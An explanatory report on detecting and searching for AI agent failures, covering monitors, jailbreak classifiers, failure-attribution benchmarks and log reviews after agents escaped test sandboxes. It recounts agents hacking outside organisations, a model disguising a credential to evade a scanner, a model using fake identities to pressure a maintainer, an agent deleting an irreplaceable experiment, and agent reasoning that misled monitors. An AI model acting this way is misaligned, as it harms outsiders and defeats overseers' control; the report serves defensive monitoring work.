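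For incident matching, whether an event that separates the harmful runs from the harmless ones happens early enough for somebody to act matters more than whether the alarm counts as early classification. The table contains such events. Suppose each check of a run costs $50 and each upload does $2,000 of damage. Checking all 2,000 runs with a missing package would cost $100,000 to prevent $8,000 of damage. Checking only the 40 runs at the sign-up page would cost $2,000, for a net gain of $6,000. Waiting for the third event would cut the cost to $400, but if the staff had time to stop only two of the four uploads, the net gain would be $3,600. If software could pause the agent immediately, all four uploads could be stopped and the net gain from waiting would be $7,600.

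Wu and colleagues give a similar example from a chemical plant, where foam in a distillation column costs $1,000 to clean up and an engineer can prevent it for $200. They say the system breaks even with one real alarm for every five false ones, which is slightly too generous because six interventions would cost $1,200. At least one alarm in five has to be real for the system to break even.

Later events do not help when two whole sequences look alike, as they might with a port sweep during a hacking test. The engineer then needs context, such as the list of targets the task permits. Context can also justify an early alarm. If a run should have no internet access, a successful visit to a sign-up page is a failure whatever the agent does next.

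Wu and colleagues exempt from their objection alarms that depend on a value rather than on the first part of a shape, such as an alarm when the pressure in a boiler approaches its limit or a reading leaves its acceptable range. They also exempt counts of completed events. Many useful rules for agents are of these kinds, including limits on blocked connections or new accounts.

Acting on an early match can also be worthwhile if the response is mild. For example, the system could start keeping fuller logs at the first event without alerting anybody. Achenchabe and colleagues list reversible decisions as a topic for further research. The existing methods have no settled ranking. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) compared nine of them in *Early Classification of Time Series* but noted that the field still lacked a shared way to evaluate them, so an organisation would have to test the candidates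 on its own runs, including the harmless ones.

### Unfamiliar patterns and their causes

Event records can also reveal failures that match nothing in the library. An engineer can count how often each event follows another in ordinary runs and flag rare pairs. Like other anomaly detection, this can miss a failure already present in the training records. For example, the agents' first message board at OpenAI was already present in those records by June.

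Some recent research instead tracks signs of risk as a model works. Schirmer and colleagues, for instance, treat monitoring a language model as a series of decisions. The monitor receives a new safety signal after each step and raises an alarm when the signals indicate that the risk has passed a threshold. This method doesn't need a library of past failures, but it also doesn't identify what caused the risk.

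*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which describes that work, proposes a system that would also look for the cause. It predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and treats any large departure from that prediction as a surprise. It then estimates how far the AI system's data, hardware or model might account for the surprise. Developers can train it partly on records that link past behaviour to known causes, which a case library could supply.

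CENTRY is still a proposal. Banerjee and Raju offer an illustrative example and mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, but their list of contributions includes no experiment on a deployed system. They also acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. Their first version leaves out external tools and the AI system's setting, although they say developers could add these. Those additions would be essential for agents, because failures like Anthropic's three incidents depend on the setting as well as the model.

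## Matching conversations and agent runs

Some failures, such as a chatbot falsely promising a refund, don't change the usual metrics, so software has to find them by comparing the text itself with past cases. It can look up the most similar stored cases, apply a detector trained on variations of a few failures, or have a language model read a whole run alongside descriptions of past failures.

### Looking up the nearest cases

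A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as safe and unsafe. Developers usually teach it about a new kind of failure by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), which can take days or weeks. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a classifier from Meta that developers can update within minutes or hours by adding cases to a library. Each case consists of a user's prompt, a safe or unsafe label, a short explanation and an embedding. The classifier handles a new prompt as follows:

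1. Software computes the new prompt's embedding.
2. It finds the two closest safe cases and the two closest unsafe ones.
3. It adds these four cases, with their labels and explanations, to the text that the language model receives.
4. The language model gives a probability that the new prompt is unsafe.

The same method could check a chatbot's answers. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes "I've approved your refund, although the 30 days have passed", and the library's only failures are insults and leaked addresses. The retrieved cases have nothing to do with refunds, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.2, below the alarm level of 0.5. The team then adds the airline's false promise as a failure, along with a harmless look-alike in which a chatbot approves a refund within the permitted period. Both are now among the nearest cases, and the probability rises to 0.8. The team gets an alert,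 although nobody has retrained the model. (These figures are invented.)

Chen and colleagues tested how adding cases to the original library affected the classifier's performance on a mixture of unsafe prompts and ordinary image captions. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all alarm levels and has a maximum of 1. Adding 1,691 cases raised the score from 0.229 to 0.791. The new cases came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the experiment shows that the classifier can quickly learn to recognise failures like those in the new cases, but not that it can recognise other kinds.

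A small number of well-chosen cases provided much of the benefit. On prompts disguised with typing errors, extra spaces and similar tricks, the average score was 0.235 without the new cases, 0.501 with 212 of them and 0.677 with all 1,691, so the 212 cases brought 60% of the improvement. The researchers chose them by grouping similar cases and keeping the most central one from each group, which a team with a large library could also do.

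In another test, they reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its answer from safe to unsafe for 99.5% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the underlying model's safety training. For incident matching, this suggests that a mislabeled harmless case could cause many false alarms, while adding harmless look-alikes may prevent fewer of them than a team hopes.

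A library can also store rules instead of examples. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves the relevant parts of a hate speech policy and asks a model whether a text violates them. Its reported accuracy is comparable to that of leading commercial systems, and the policy can be changed without retraining. The shop could likewise retrieve its current refund policy, which would cover false promises unlike any in the library. But this works only if someone has already written the rule, and past failures often show that a rule was missing.

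Both systems evaluate short texts. A single embedding of a 200-step agent run would blend the one step that matters with 199 others. A team could embed each step separately, but would then lose the order of events.

### Training a detector on a few cases

When a failure can take many forms, a team can generate variations of it and train a detector on them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. They had a language model write up to 1,000 variations for each of six jailbreak strategies, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a classifier on these variations and on ordinary prompts.

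With one observed example of each strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. One strategy, for instance, hides a harmful request in a code. Its familiar attacks used number codes or shifted each letter along the alphabet, and its unfamiliar variants used Morse code.

About 12% of attacks, familiar and unfamiliar combined, succeeded against a classifier trained only on the observed examples, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used all the variations. They also had a language model write text-search patterns to block the attacks. These patterns worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect of narrow signatures.

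Every unfamiliar attack was an adaptation of a known strategy, so the 93.6% doesn't estimate how well the method would detect a new kind of failure. The test may also understate how often the method would raise false alarms. Refusals of ordinary prompts barely rose, but Peng and colleagues drew their harmless training and test prompts from the same collection, which they acknowledge partly explains the result. They also caution against relying on the method alone when a single output could do serious harm, because somebody has to observe an attack before the team can respond.

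Agent runs are harder to vary than prompts because a realistic variation needs plausible results from every tool the agent uses. For the public-repository case, an engineer might change the site, the task and the wording, but keep the conflicting instructions and the repeated attempts. Each variation would need a matching harmless run in which the user had permitted the post. The engineer should keep some real failures for testing, since a detector trained on the variations might learn only the writing habits of the model that generated them.

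*CatchBench* (2026) describes a large collection of such altered runs, Who&When Pro, which was made for testing and contains 12,326 runs with deliberately inserted errors. There is also evidence that a small trained detector can work on agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a model trained to find mistakes in agent runs. Scout has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards, but it located mistakes better than six much larger general-purpose models. It also worked on scientific tasks, although its training runs came only from software engineering and computer use. However, the researchers had about 2,500 runs in which people had marked the first mistake, so Scout is not an example of learning from a handful of cases.

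### Reading the whole run

A filter that checks one action at a time can miss a failure that depends on several. OpenAI reports that its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a credential, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. Editing text and running a program are both ordinary actions, so the failure becomes clear only when a reviewer sees that the model did both to get past the earlier block.

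In a run described by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the automatic test scored the run as solved. Deleting files is often a sensible response to a full disk, so a reviewer would need to know what the files were and whether the agent had checked for a copy.

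OpenAI has described two systems that use a language model to review whole runs.

| | Internal coding agents (described in March 2026) | Long-running model (described in July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the monitor reads | Everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and written reasoning | The whole run so far, as it develops |
| How soon | After the agent has acted; more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes | While the model is working |
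| What it can stop | It cannot block an action in advance; it alerts staff | It can pause the session until the user has looked at it |
| Share of use covered | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Not published |

The system for coding agents has the longer record. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI used it on tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, which is few enough for people to review.

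A low number of alerts doesn't show that the monitor found most of the failures. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and some they had not. This is useful evidence, but employees tend to report what they can see, and a failure that looked like success to an employee might also have looked like success to the monitor.

The 99.9% figure also applies only to internal coding traffic. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. Research runs like those that led to the Hugging Face attack were a separate category. An organisation that quotes a percentage like this should also list the kinds of run it excludes.

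Neither system clearly matches live activity to past incidents. OpenAI used past failures to build evaluations for the long-running model and replayed them to test the new safeguards, but it doesn't say that either monitor receives descriptions of particular past failures. The July monitor looks more generally for signs that a model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. Adding case records to such a monitor would be a small technical step, but the effect on recall and false alarms would need testing.

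### Turning a case record into instructions

A reviewing model needs more than a summary of the old incident. For the public-repository case, a weak instruction might be:

> Report any run in which the agent publishes something it should not, as in the NanoGPT incident.

The reviewing model would have to guess what the agent was allowed to publish. It might give too much weight to the benchmark, which was an accidental detail, and its answer would give a person nothing to check. A better instruction would be:

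> The attached list shows where this agent may post. Report the run if the agent posts, or tries to post, anywhere else, even if something blocked the attempt. Identify the step where the agent received its posting instructions and the step where it posted or tried to post. Do not report the run if the user approved the destination beforehand, but do not count the agent's own claim of permission as approval. If the list is missing, answer "cannot tell".

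In this version, the reviewing model should report an attempt to post even if it fails, because the attempt is the first observable sign in the case record. The exception for approved posts comes from the harmless look-alikes in the case record. The "cannot tell" answer prevents missing data from counting as a clean result.

There is some evidence that precise definitions help. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines runs in which agents failed by leaving something out, where it is not obvious which step should count as the failure. When the researchers told a reviewing model to choose the point at which the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another. They conclude that most of its earlier errors came from defining the decisive step differently rather than from an inability to read the run.

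*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) turns each error category into a statement that a run can satisfy or fail, such as "the trace contains no formatting error". If a run fails the statement, the system reports only the steps backed by verified evidence. A library could treat each case record the same way.

The number of instructions affects the cost. Suppose an organisation's agents complete 20,000 runs a month, each run contains 300,000 tokens, and the reviewing model costs $1 per million tokens (the figures are invented). Reading every run once costs $6,000 a month. Checking 30 failure descriptions in separate readings costs $180,000. Checking all 30 in one reading costs little more than $6,000, but the reviewing model may overlook some of them. A compromise is to use a cheap first reading to choose the runs that need a closer one, as Anthropic did when it searched its old records.

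### How well models locate failures

A useful alert should also identify where the failure began. Otherwise, a person may have to read hundreds of steps to check the alert. Researchers measure how well a system does this on runs where people have already marked the mistakes.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test containing 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 runs with 841 errors. A reviewing model has to give the location and category of each error.

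*FALAT* (2026) presents a method that traces how later steps depend on earlier ones, and reports results for automatically generated and hand-built agent systems. In the same year, Rahman and colleagues had six general-purpose models look for the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps.

| Test | What the model had to find | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Decisive step | 14.2% |
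| Deshpande and colleagues, 2025: information search | Location and category of each error | 18.3% |
| Deshpande and colleagues, 2025: software | Location and category of each error | 5.0% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026: generated systems | Exact step | 46.0% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026: hand-built systems | Exact step | 29.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, September 2026: software | First mistake | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, September 2026: computer use | First mistake | 32.3% |

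The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks, runs and models differ, but they suggest that newer models and specialised methods have improved on the 2025 results without making the task easy. Other specialised methods from August 2026 have similar results. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 34.1% across its tests. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% for a method that removes irrelevant details before a model looks for the decisive step. The models that Rahman and colleagues tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest, so current models may do better.

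Long runs are particularly difficult. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy in identifying the decisive step fell to nearly zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. Rahman and colleagues also found that accuracy declined with length. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tested six methods on 1,140 failed runs, and all six did worse on them than on Who&When. Some runs may not fit into a model's input. Three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested could not take in the software runs, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

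Zhang and colleagues found that a model was best at identifying the responsible agent when it received the whole log at once, but usually best at identifying the decisive step when it read one step at a time. On the hand-built systems, they combined the two methods by using the whole log to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy on the decisive step from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used 70% more tokens than reading step by step.

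An approximate answer may be good enough for an alert. When the model read the whole log at once, it picked a step within five steps of the decisive one in 43.1% of the runs from hand-built systems. Somebody checking that range would read 11 steps instead of 100, but in more than half of these runs the decisive step would be outside it.

Deciding whether a run failed is easier than finding the first mistake, and an alarm depends mainly on that decision. Even on this easier task, Rahman and colleagues found that every general-purpose model they tested was biased, either flagging too many correct runs or missing real failures. An organisation therefore needs to test its chosen model on harmless runs that resemble failures as well as on real failures.

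Published scores can also mislead. In one set of customer-service runs in *Structural Baselines*, always naming the last step, without reading the run, is right 96% of the time. Two papers that use the TRAIL runs define "location accuracy" differently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) counts the share of reported locations that are correct, a form of precision. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* counts the share of marked locations that the model found, a form of recall. A model that reported two of ten errors, both correctly, would score 100% under the first definition and 20% under the second.

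These tests measure diagnosis more than early warning. *CatchBench* points out that the labels in TRAIL apply to completed runs, so a good score does not show that a model could have raised the alarm in time. To test that, a team could show a reviewing model the first 20 steps of a past failure, then the first 40, and so on, and record when it first raises an alarm. The team should do the same with harmless runs, for the reasons given in the previous section.

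Better models cannot make up for missing records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that when details were missing from the record, accuracy fell by 76% for finding the responsible step and by 22% for finding the responsible agent. A company that keeps only the timing of model calls may still learn which agent failed, but it will rarely learn at which step.

### When the reviewing model believes the agent

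AI models read most of the transcripts for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these models were similar to the ones that had carried out the attack, and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed their analysis. He called the analysis "very credulous". The article gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often this led to a wrong conclusion.

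The agents' vocabulary made the problem worse. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the answer to their task by cheating, because they believed the automatic grader would search their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up that check. A reviewing model could misread such a message if it did not know the term, or report a safeguard that did not exist if it believed the agents.

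Reviewing each run twice, once with the agent's written reasoning and once with only its actions and their results, is better than removing the reasoning altogether. The reasoning contains some of the earliest warnings, but the agent's explanations can also influence the review. If the actions alone look like a failure but the reasoning makes the run seem acceptable, a person should check whether the explanation is true. A team might reserve the second review for runs in which the agent could do serious damage, since it roughly doubles the number of readings.

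Evidence should come from records that the agent cannot change. If an agent writes that its user approved a post, the reviewing model should look for the user's message or an entry in the list of permitted destinations. The tool-call record may not be enough by itself, since some agents in the attack disguised their commands. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* offers a way to enforce this evidence requirement, as long as an agent's statement about its own permission does not count as verified evidence.

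A team can also repeat a suspected mistake in a test environment instead of relying on the log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, re-running and altering suspected steps modestly raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step, from 30.3% to 33.3%. The method is unsuitable for actions that would affect outsiders.

Using several models may help if they make different mistakes. OpenAI staff have said that the company reviews its internal coding runs several times with different models, including older ones. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they have all read the same persuasive explanation. Reviewing models may also not understand the agents' terms, and a glossary would help with that. By the end of their work, the METR investigators had learned much of the agents' language and could have given a reviewing model the definitions.

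Whichever remedy a team chooses, it can test whether false excuses make the reviewing model miss failures. Suppose the model flags 45 of 50 known failures, a recall of 90%. The team then adds a false excuse to each transcript, such as "the user has already approved this", without changing any action. If the model now flags only 30, its recall has fallen to 60%, and the excuses caused the drop. The team should also add true explanations to harmless runs, because a model that ignored every explanation would flag many posts that users really had approved.

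## Searching old records for a newly discovered failure

Live monitoring can't show whether a newly discovered failure has happened before, so someone has to search the stored telemetry, most of which nobody has ever read.

### The procedure

A retrospective search has seven steps:

1. State the failure as a question that the records can answer. "Has a model been reckless?" is too vague. "Did a run get an answer from a public web address when its environment should have been sealed?" is specific enough for software to check.
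2. Define which records are eligible, and write down what the search leaves out.
3. Run a cheap, broad filter over all of them, such as a text search for web addresses. The filter should let through plenty of harmless records, because nobody is likely to look again at the ones it rejects.
4. Have a language model review the records that the filter flags.
5. Confirm the remaining cases by hand. When one turns out to be real, search all the records for the affected organisation's name and address, because other runs may have reached the same target.
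6. Notify the people and organisations affected.
7. Keep the query running on new data.

Anthropic's review of its own tests in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented example. It found real incidents very quickly, but it went wrong at the second step.

### Anthropic's first search

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing whether Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. The same day, it found transcripts in which this might have happened and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. In four of the six runs, Claude had attacked the same company, whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. The earliest incidents dated from April.

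On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic published its findings three days later.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. These runs also had internet access. One of them contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's systems in January.

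Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the gap to the use of AI agents to search the transcripts. Anthropic chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The report also describes the original set as transcripts in which Anthropic "believed" Claude could have obtained internet access, which suggests a second weakness. The search was for internet access that nobody knew about, so a set based on what staff believed about access was likely to miss some relevant transcripts.

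A safer starting point is a list that does not depend on the fact in doubt, such as the billing records for every test. If those records show 150,000 runs and the search covered 141,000, the organisation should account for the other 9,000 before it reports a result.

### The wide scan

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic broadened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all of the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subagents (helpers that a main agent starts), and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

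In the first stage, software looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The filter made this affordable. If a transcript contains 300,000 tokens and the reviewing model costs $1 per million tokens, as assumed in the previous section, reading 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $2.8 million, while reading all 481 million would cost about $144 million.

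Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began its scan of 481 million transcripts. It had found the first three by searching about 0.03% as many. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly reports that finding the incidents required the wide scan. The article concludes that the episode shows "how expensive knowing is", which is true of establishing that nothing else as serious has happened. But Anthropic learned that something had happened in two days, with a search that many smaller firms could afford.

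### What each pass could miss

The first search covered only a list of runs from cybersecurity evaluations, so it would have missed an agent that reached the internet during an ordinary coding test.

The wide scan covered far more, but its filter depended on an address appearing in the transcript. An agent that gets out through an internal service might leave only that service's internal address in its commands. OpenAI's agents got out this way, so a filter like Anthropic's might have missed some of their runs. It could also miss an address that an agent had encoded or that the logging software had cut off. A team can check for such gaps by having a model read a random sample of the transcripts the filter rejected.

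In the second stage, Claude might have accepted another model's false explanation of its own actions. Claude did recognise the four known incidents, but Anthropic had designed the scan after studying them. Four is also a very small sample. A scan with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still have a 6% chance of catching all four.

Near misses also belong in a case library. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate review of recent internal evaluations. The review found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

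A search for internet access that a model should not have had will miss failures that occur with permitted access. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the search would not match this run. It would need to look for actions against anyone outside the exercise. Those are harder to filter for, because every run with permitted access contains web addresses.

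METR may find cases that Anthropic missed. Their agreement covers an initial eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate work.

### Why the counts are not a failure rate

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After the wide scan, the count was seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, but the models had not become safer. Anthropic had mostly added records in which this failure was unlikely to occur. The denominator had also changed from runs to transcripts, and a run that uses subagents can produce several transcripts.

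A useful rate would include only the runs in which the failure could have happened. Here, that means runs in which the model had a hacking task, an open internet connection and none of the usual safeguards. If there were 350 such runs (an invented number), the rate would be 2%. That estimate would still be shaky, because four of the seven runs were repeats of one exercise and all seven used tests built by the same company.

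Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation, where the exercise could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The same failure can therefore look very rare or very common, depending on which cases are in the denominator. An organisation that publishes a count from a search should say how many of the records it searched could have contained the failure.

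### Which safeguards would have flagged the runs

Anthropic next tested whether safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers block hacking by users of its released models. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Its offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
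| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers, looking only at actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

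The cyber classifiers seem to perform best, but they could not have distinguished these runs from legitimate tests. When their input also included the instructions, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet. Anthropic leaves them out of such tests because they flag so much.

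Auto mode's results depend partly on what a model does after a block. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic suggests that auto mode blocked so little of the research model's run because the run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning called the environment a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. But the monitor flagged the research model's run only when the reasoning was included. Checking only one version, with or without the reasoning, would have missed one of the three incidents, which supports the double review suggested in the previous section.

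Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour. But it built them after the incidents, so this result doesn't show that they would catch a new kind of failure.

### Turning the search into a live check

The new monitors are Anthropic's version of the seventh step. In cybersecurity evaluations, a classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments, but modified it so that training would not reward models for evading it. Any organisation that uses alerts during training needs to consider whether it is rewarding evasion.

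Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling easily misses rare failures. Three of the four incidents happened in a single run each, so a review of 10% of runs would have had a 90% chance of missing each one. Reuters reports that Anthropic had real-time monitoring but had not applied it to these tests because of a misunderstanding with its partner. Somebody therefore needs to check that a live query receives data from every environment it should cover, including those that suppliers run.

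In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A search team could also tighten its criteria for rejecting cases by hand, and keep a list of rejected cases to recheck if the definition of the failure changes.

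### OpenAI's log review

OpenAI missed several early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it had reason to suspect other cases in its logs. At the end of July, sources told Reuters that OpenAI's review had found further escapes, all limited, and one said that none of the agents were thought to have left the company's network. The later results were much more serious, and by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

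OpenAI is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of logs. It starts with a broad search, narrows the results in three rounds of AI review, and then has human investigators examine each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it prioritises cases by the type and severity of their effect on outsiders. One month into the review, it had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to find more cases.

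A higher count of incidents emerged in November, when California sued OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state says OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these cases publicly. These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

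The figures of 80 and 100 are compatible because the first counts losses of control and the second counts organisations, and a single loss of control can affect several organisations. OpenAI also sends a notice when it is unsure whether the data its agents reached was meant to be public. The newsletter thezvi relays a much larger figure from Axios, which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of those are probably candidates that still need review, like the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter flagged, so they don't belong in the count of confirmed cases.

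Outsiders found some of the activity without access to OpenAI's logs. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits that agents made to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Agents' requests had also exposed a user's access key on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. OpenAI can use these cases to check its search filter because outsiders found them independently of it. If the filter doesn't flag the runs behind the wiki edits, it is probably missing other cases too.

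### When and whom to notify

OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. The rule is sensible because it depends on what happened to the organisation rather than on the model's intent. It also covers cases where nobody can show that private data leaked.

The notices have sometimes been slow. In June, OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in unauthorised ways. OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August, but the company didn't notify the agencies until between 10 and 24 September, roughly four to six weeks later. Anthropic notified those affected three days after identifying its first incidents, although it had three organisations to contact and OpenAI had more than 100. A month's delay could harm someone whose passwords an agent has copied.

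An organisation should send the first notice as soon as a person has confirmed the access, without waiting to establish the cause. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had also contributed, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. If it had waited for that analysis, the affected organisations would have learned of the attacks six weeks later.

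The notice should include the times in UTC, the addresses the agent connected from, the accounts it used and the data it reached. The recipient can then search its own logs, which may show effects that the agent's transcript does not. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything, so without these details they would have had little idea where to start looking.

OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether and when to make an incident public. Mackenzie Arnold, cited by thezvi, objects that other reporting systems allow a delay of at most 90 days and almost never defer to the victim's wishes. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the developer treats the victim's identity and the agent's behaviour as separate disclosures. The victim may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but those reasons seldom apply to describing what the agent did.

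### Reviews elsewhere and a shared supplier

Other developers have published much less about their searches. NPR reports that Meta has said its AI systems also hacked into places they should not have, and The Next Web reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. Neither account gives how many runs Meta searched or what it searched for. OpenAI's statement that every major lab has identified the problem is weak evidence about Google, since it comes from a company defending itself in court and gives no details of any search.

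METR also searched its own evaluations, and announced in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). It promised a fuller account. A result like this is hard to interpret unless readers know the number of runs, the filter and the kinds of test. An organisation that ran 200 tests in sealed environments and one that ran 200,000 with internet access could both truthfully report finding nothing.

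OpenAI describes a test by Irregular in which the fictional target's name matched a real web address and a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The model then exploited the real website. In one of Anthropic's cases, the same circumstances led Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a real company in four runs.

A supplier that works for several developers is well placed to find such a pattern. Irregular could check every fictional company name in its tests against the register of real web addresses without reading any transcripts. A developer that discovers a failure in a supplier's environment should therefore ask the supplier to search on behalf of its other customers, and name the supplier publicly so those customers can ask too.

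### What one firm must publish for another to search

To start its search, Anthropic only needed to learn from OpenAI that models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been isolated. A firm can therefore help others start searching within days of a discovery, before it finishes its own investigation.

A thorough search needs more:

- the first observable sign, in words that do not depend on the firm's internal names for its systems
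- the conditions that made the failure possible, including any supplier or software that other firms might share
- the dates and model versions, so that others can decide how far back to look
- traces that others could find in their own logs, such as account names, message formats and the public sites the agents used
- at least one transcript, with the victim's details removed, and a harmless run that resembles it
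- the limits of the firm's own search, including which records it left out and how many remained after each stage.

Anthropic has published most of this. It named Irregular, described the conditions, gave the size of each scan and released the Mythos 5 transcript. A set of harmless look-alikes would be the most useful addition.

Zahn lists the five categories OpenAI has used to sort the cases in its log review: agents got around access controls, used credentials left exposed, injected queries or commands, reached the internals of running software, or posted spam on other people's sites. These categories show the range of the problem, but an engineer could not derive a signature from them alone. For example, another firm cannot learn from the exposed credentials category where the agents found the credentials or what the logs looked like when they used them.

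OpenAI has acknowledged that it had no policy for such reports. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it had treated misalignment largely as a research question and written about it in research publications. It concedes that it is "past time" to define when and how it will share individual incidents.

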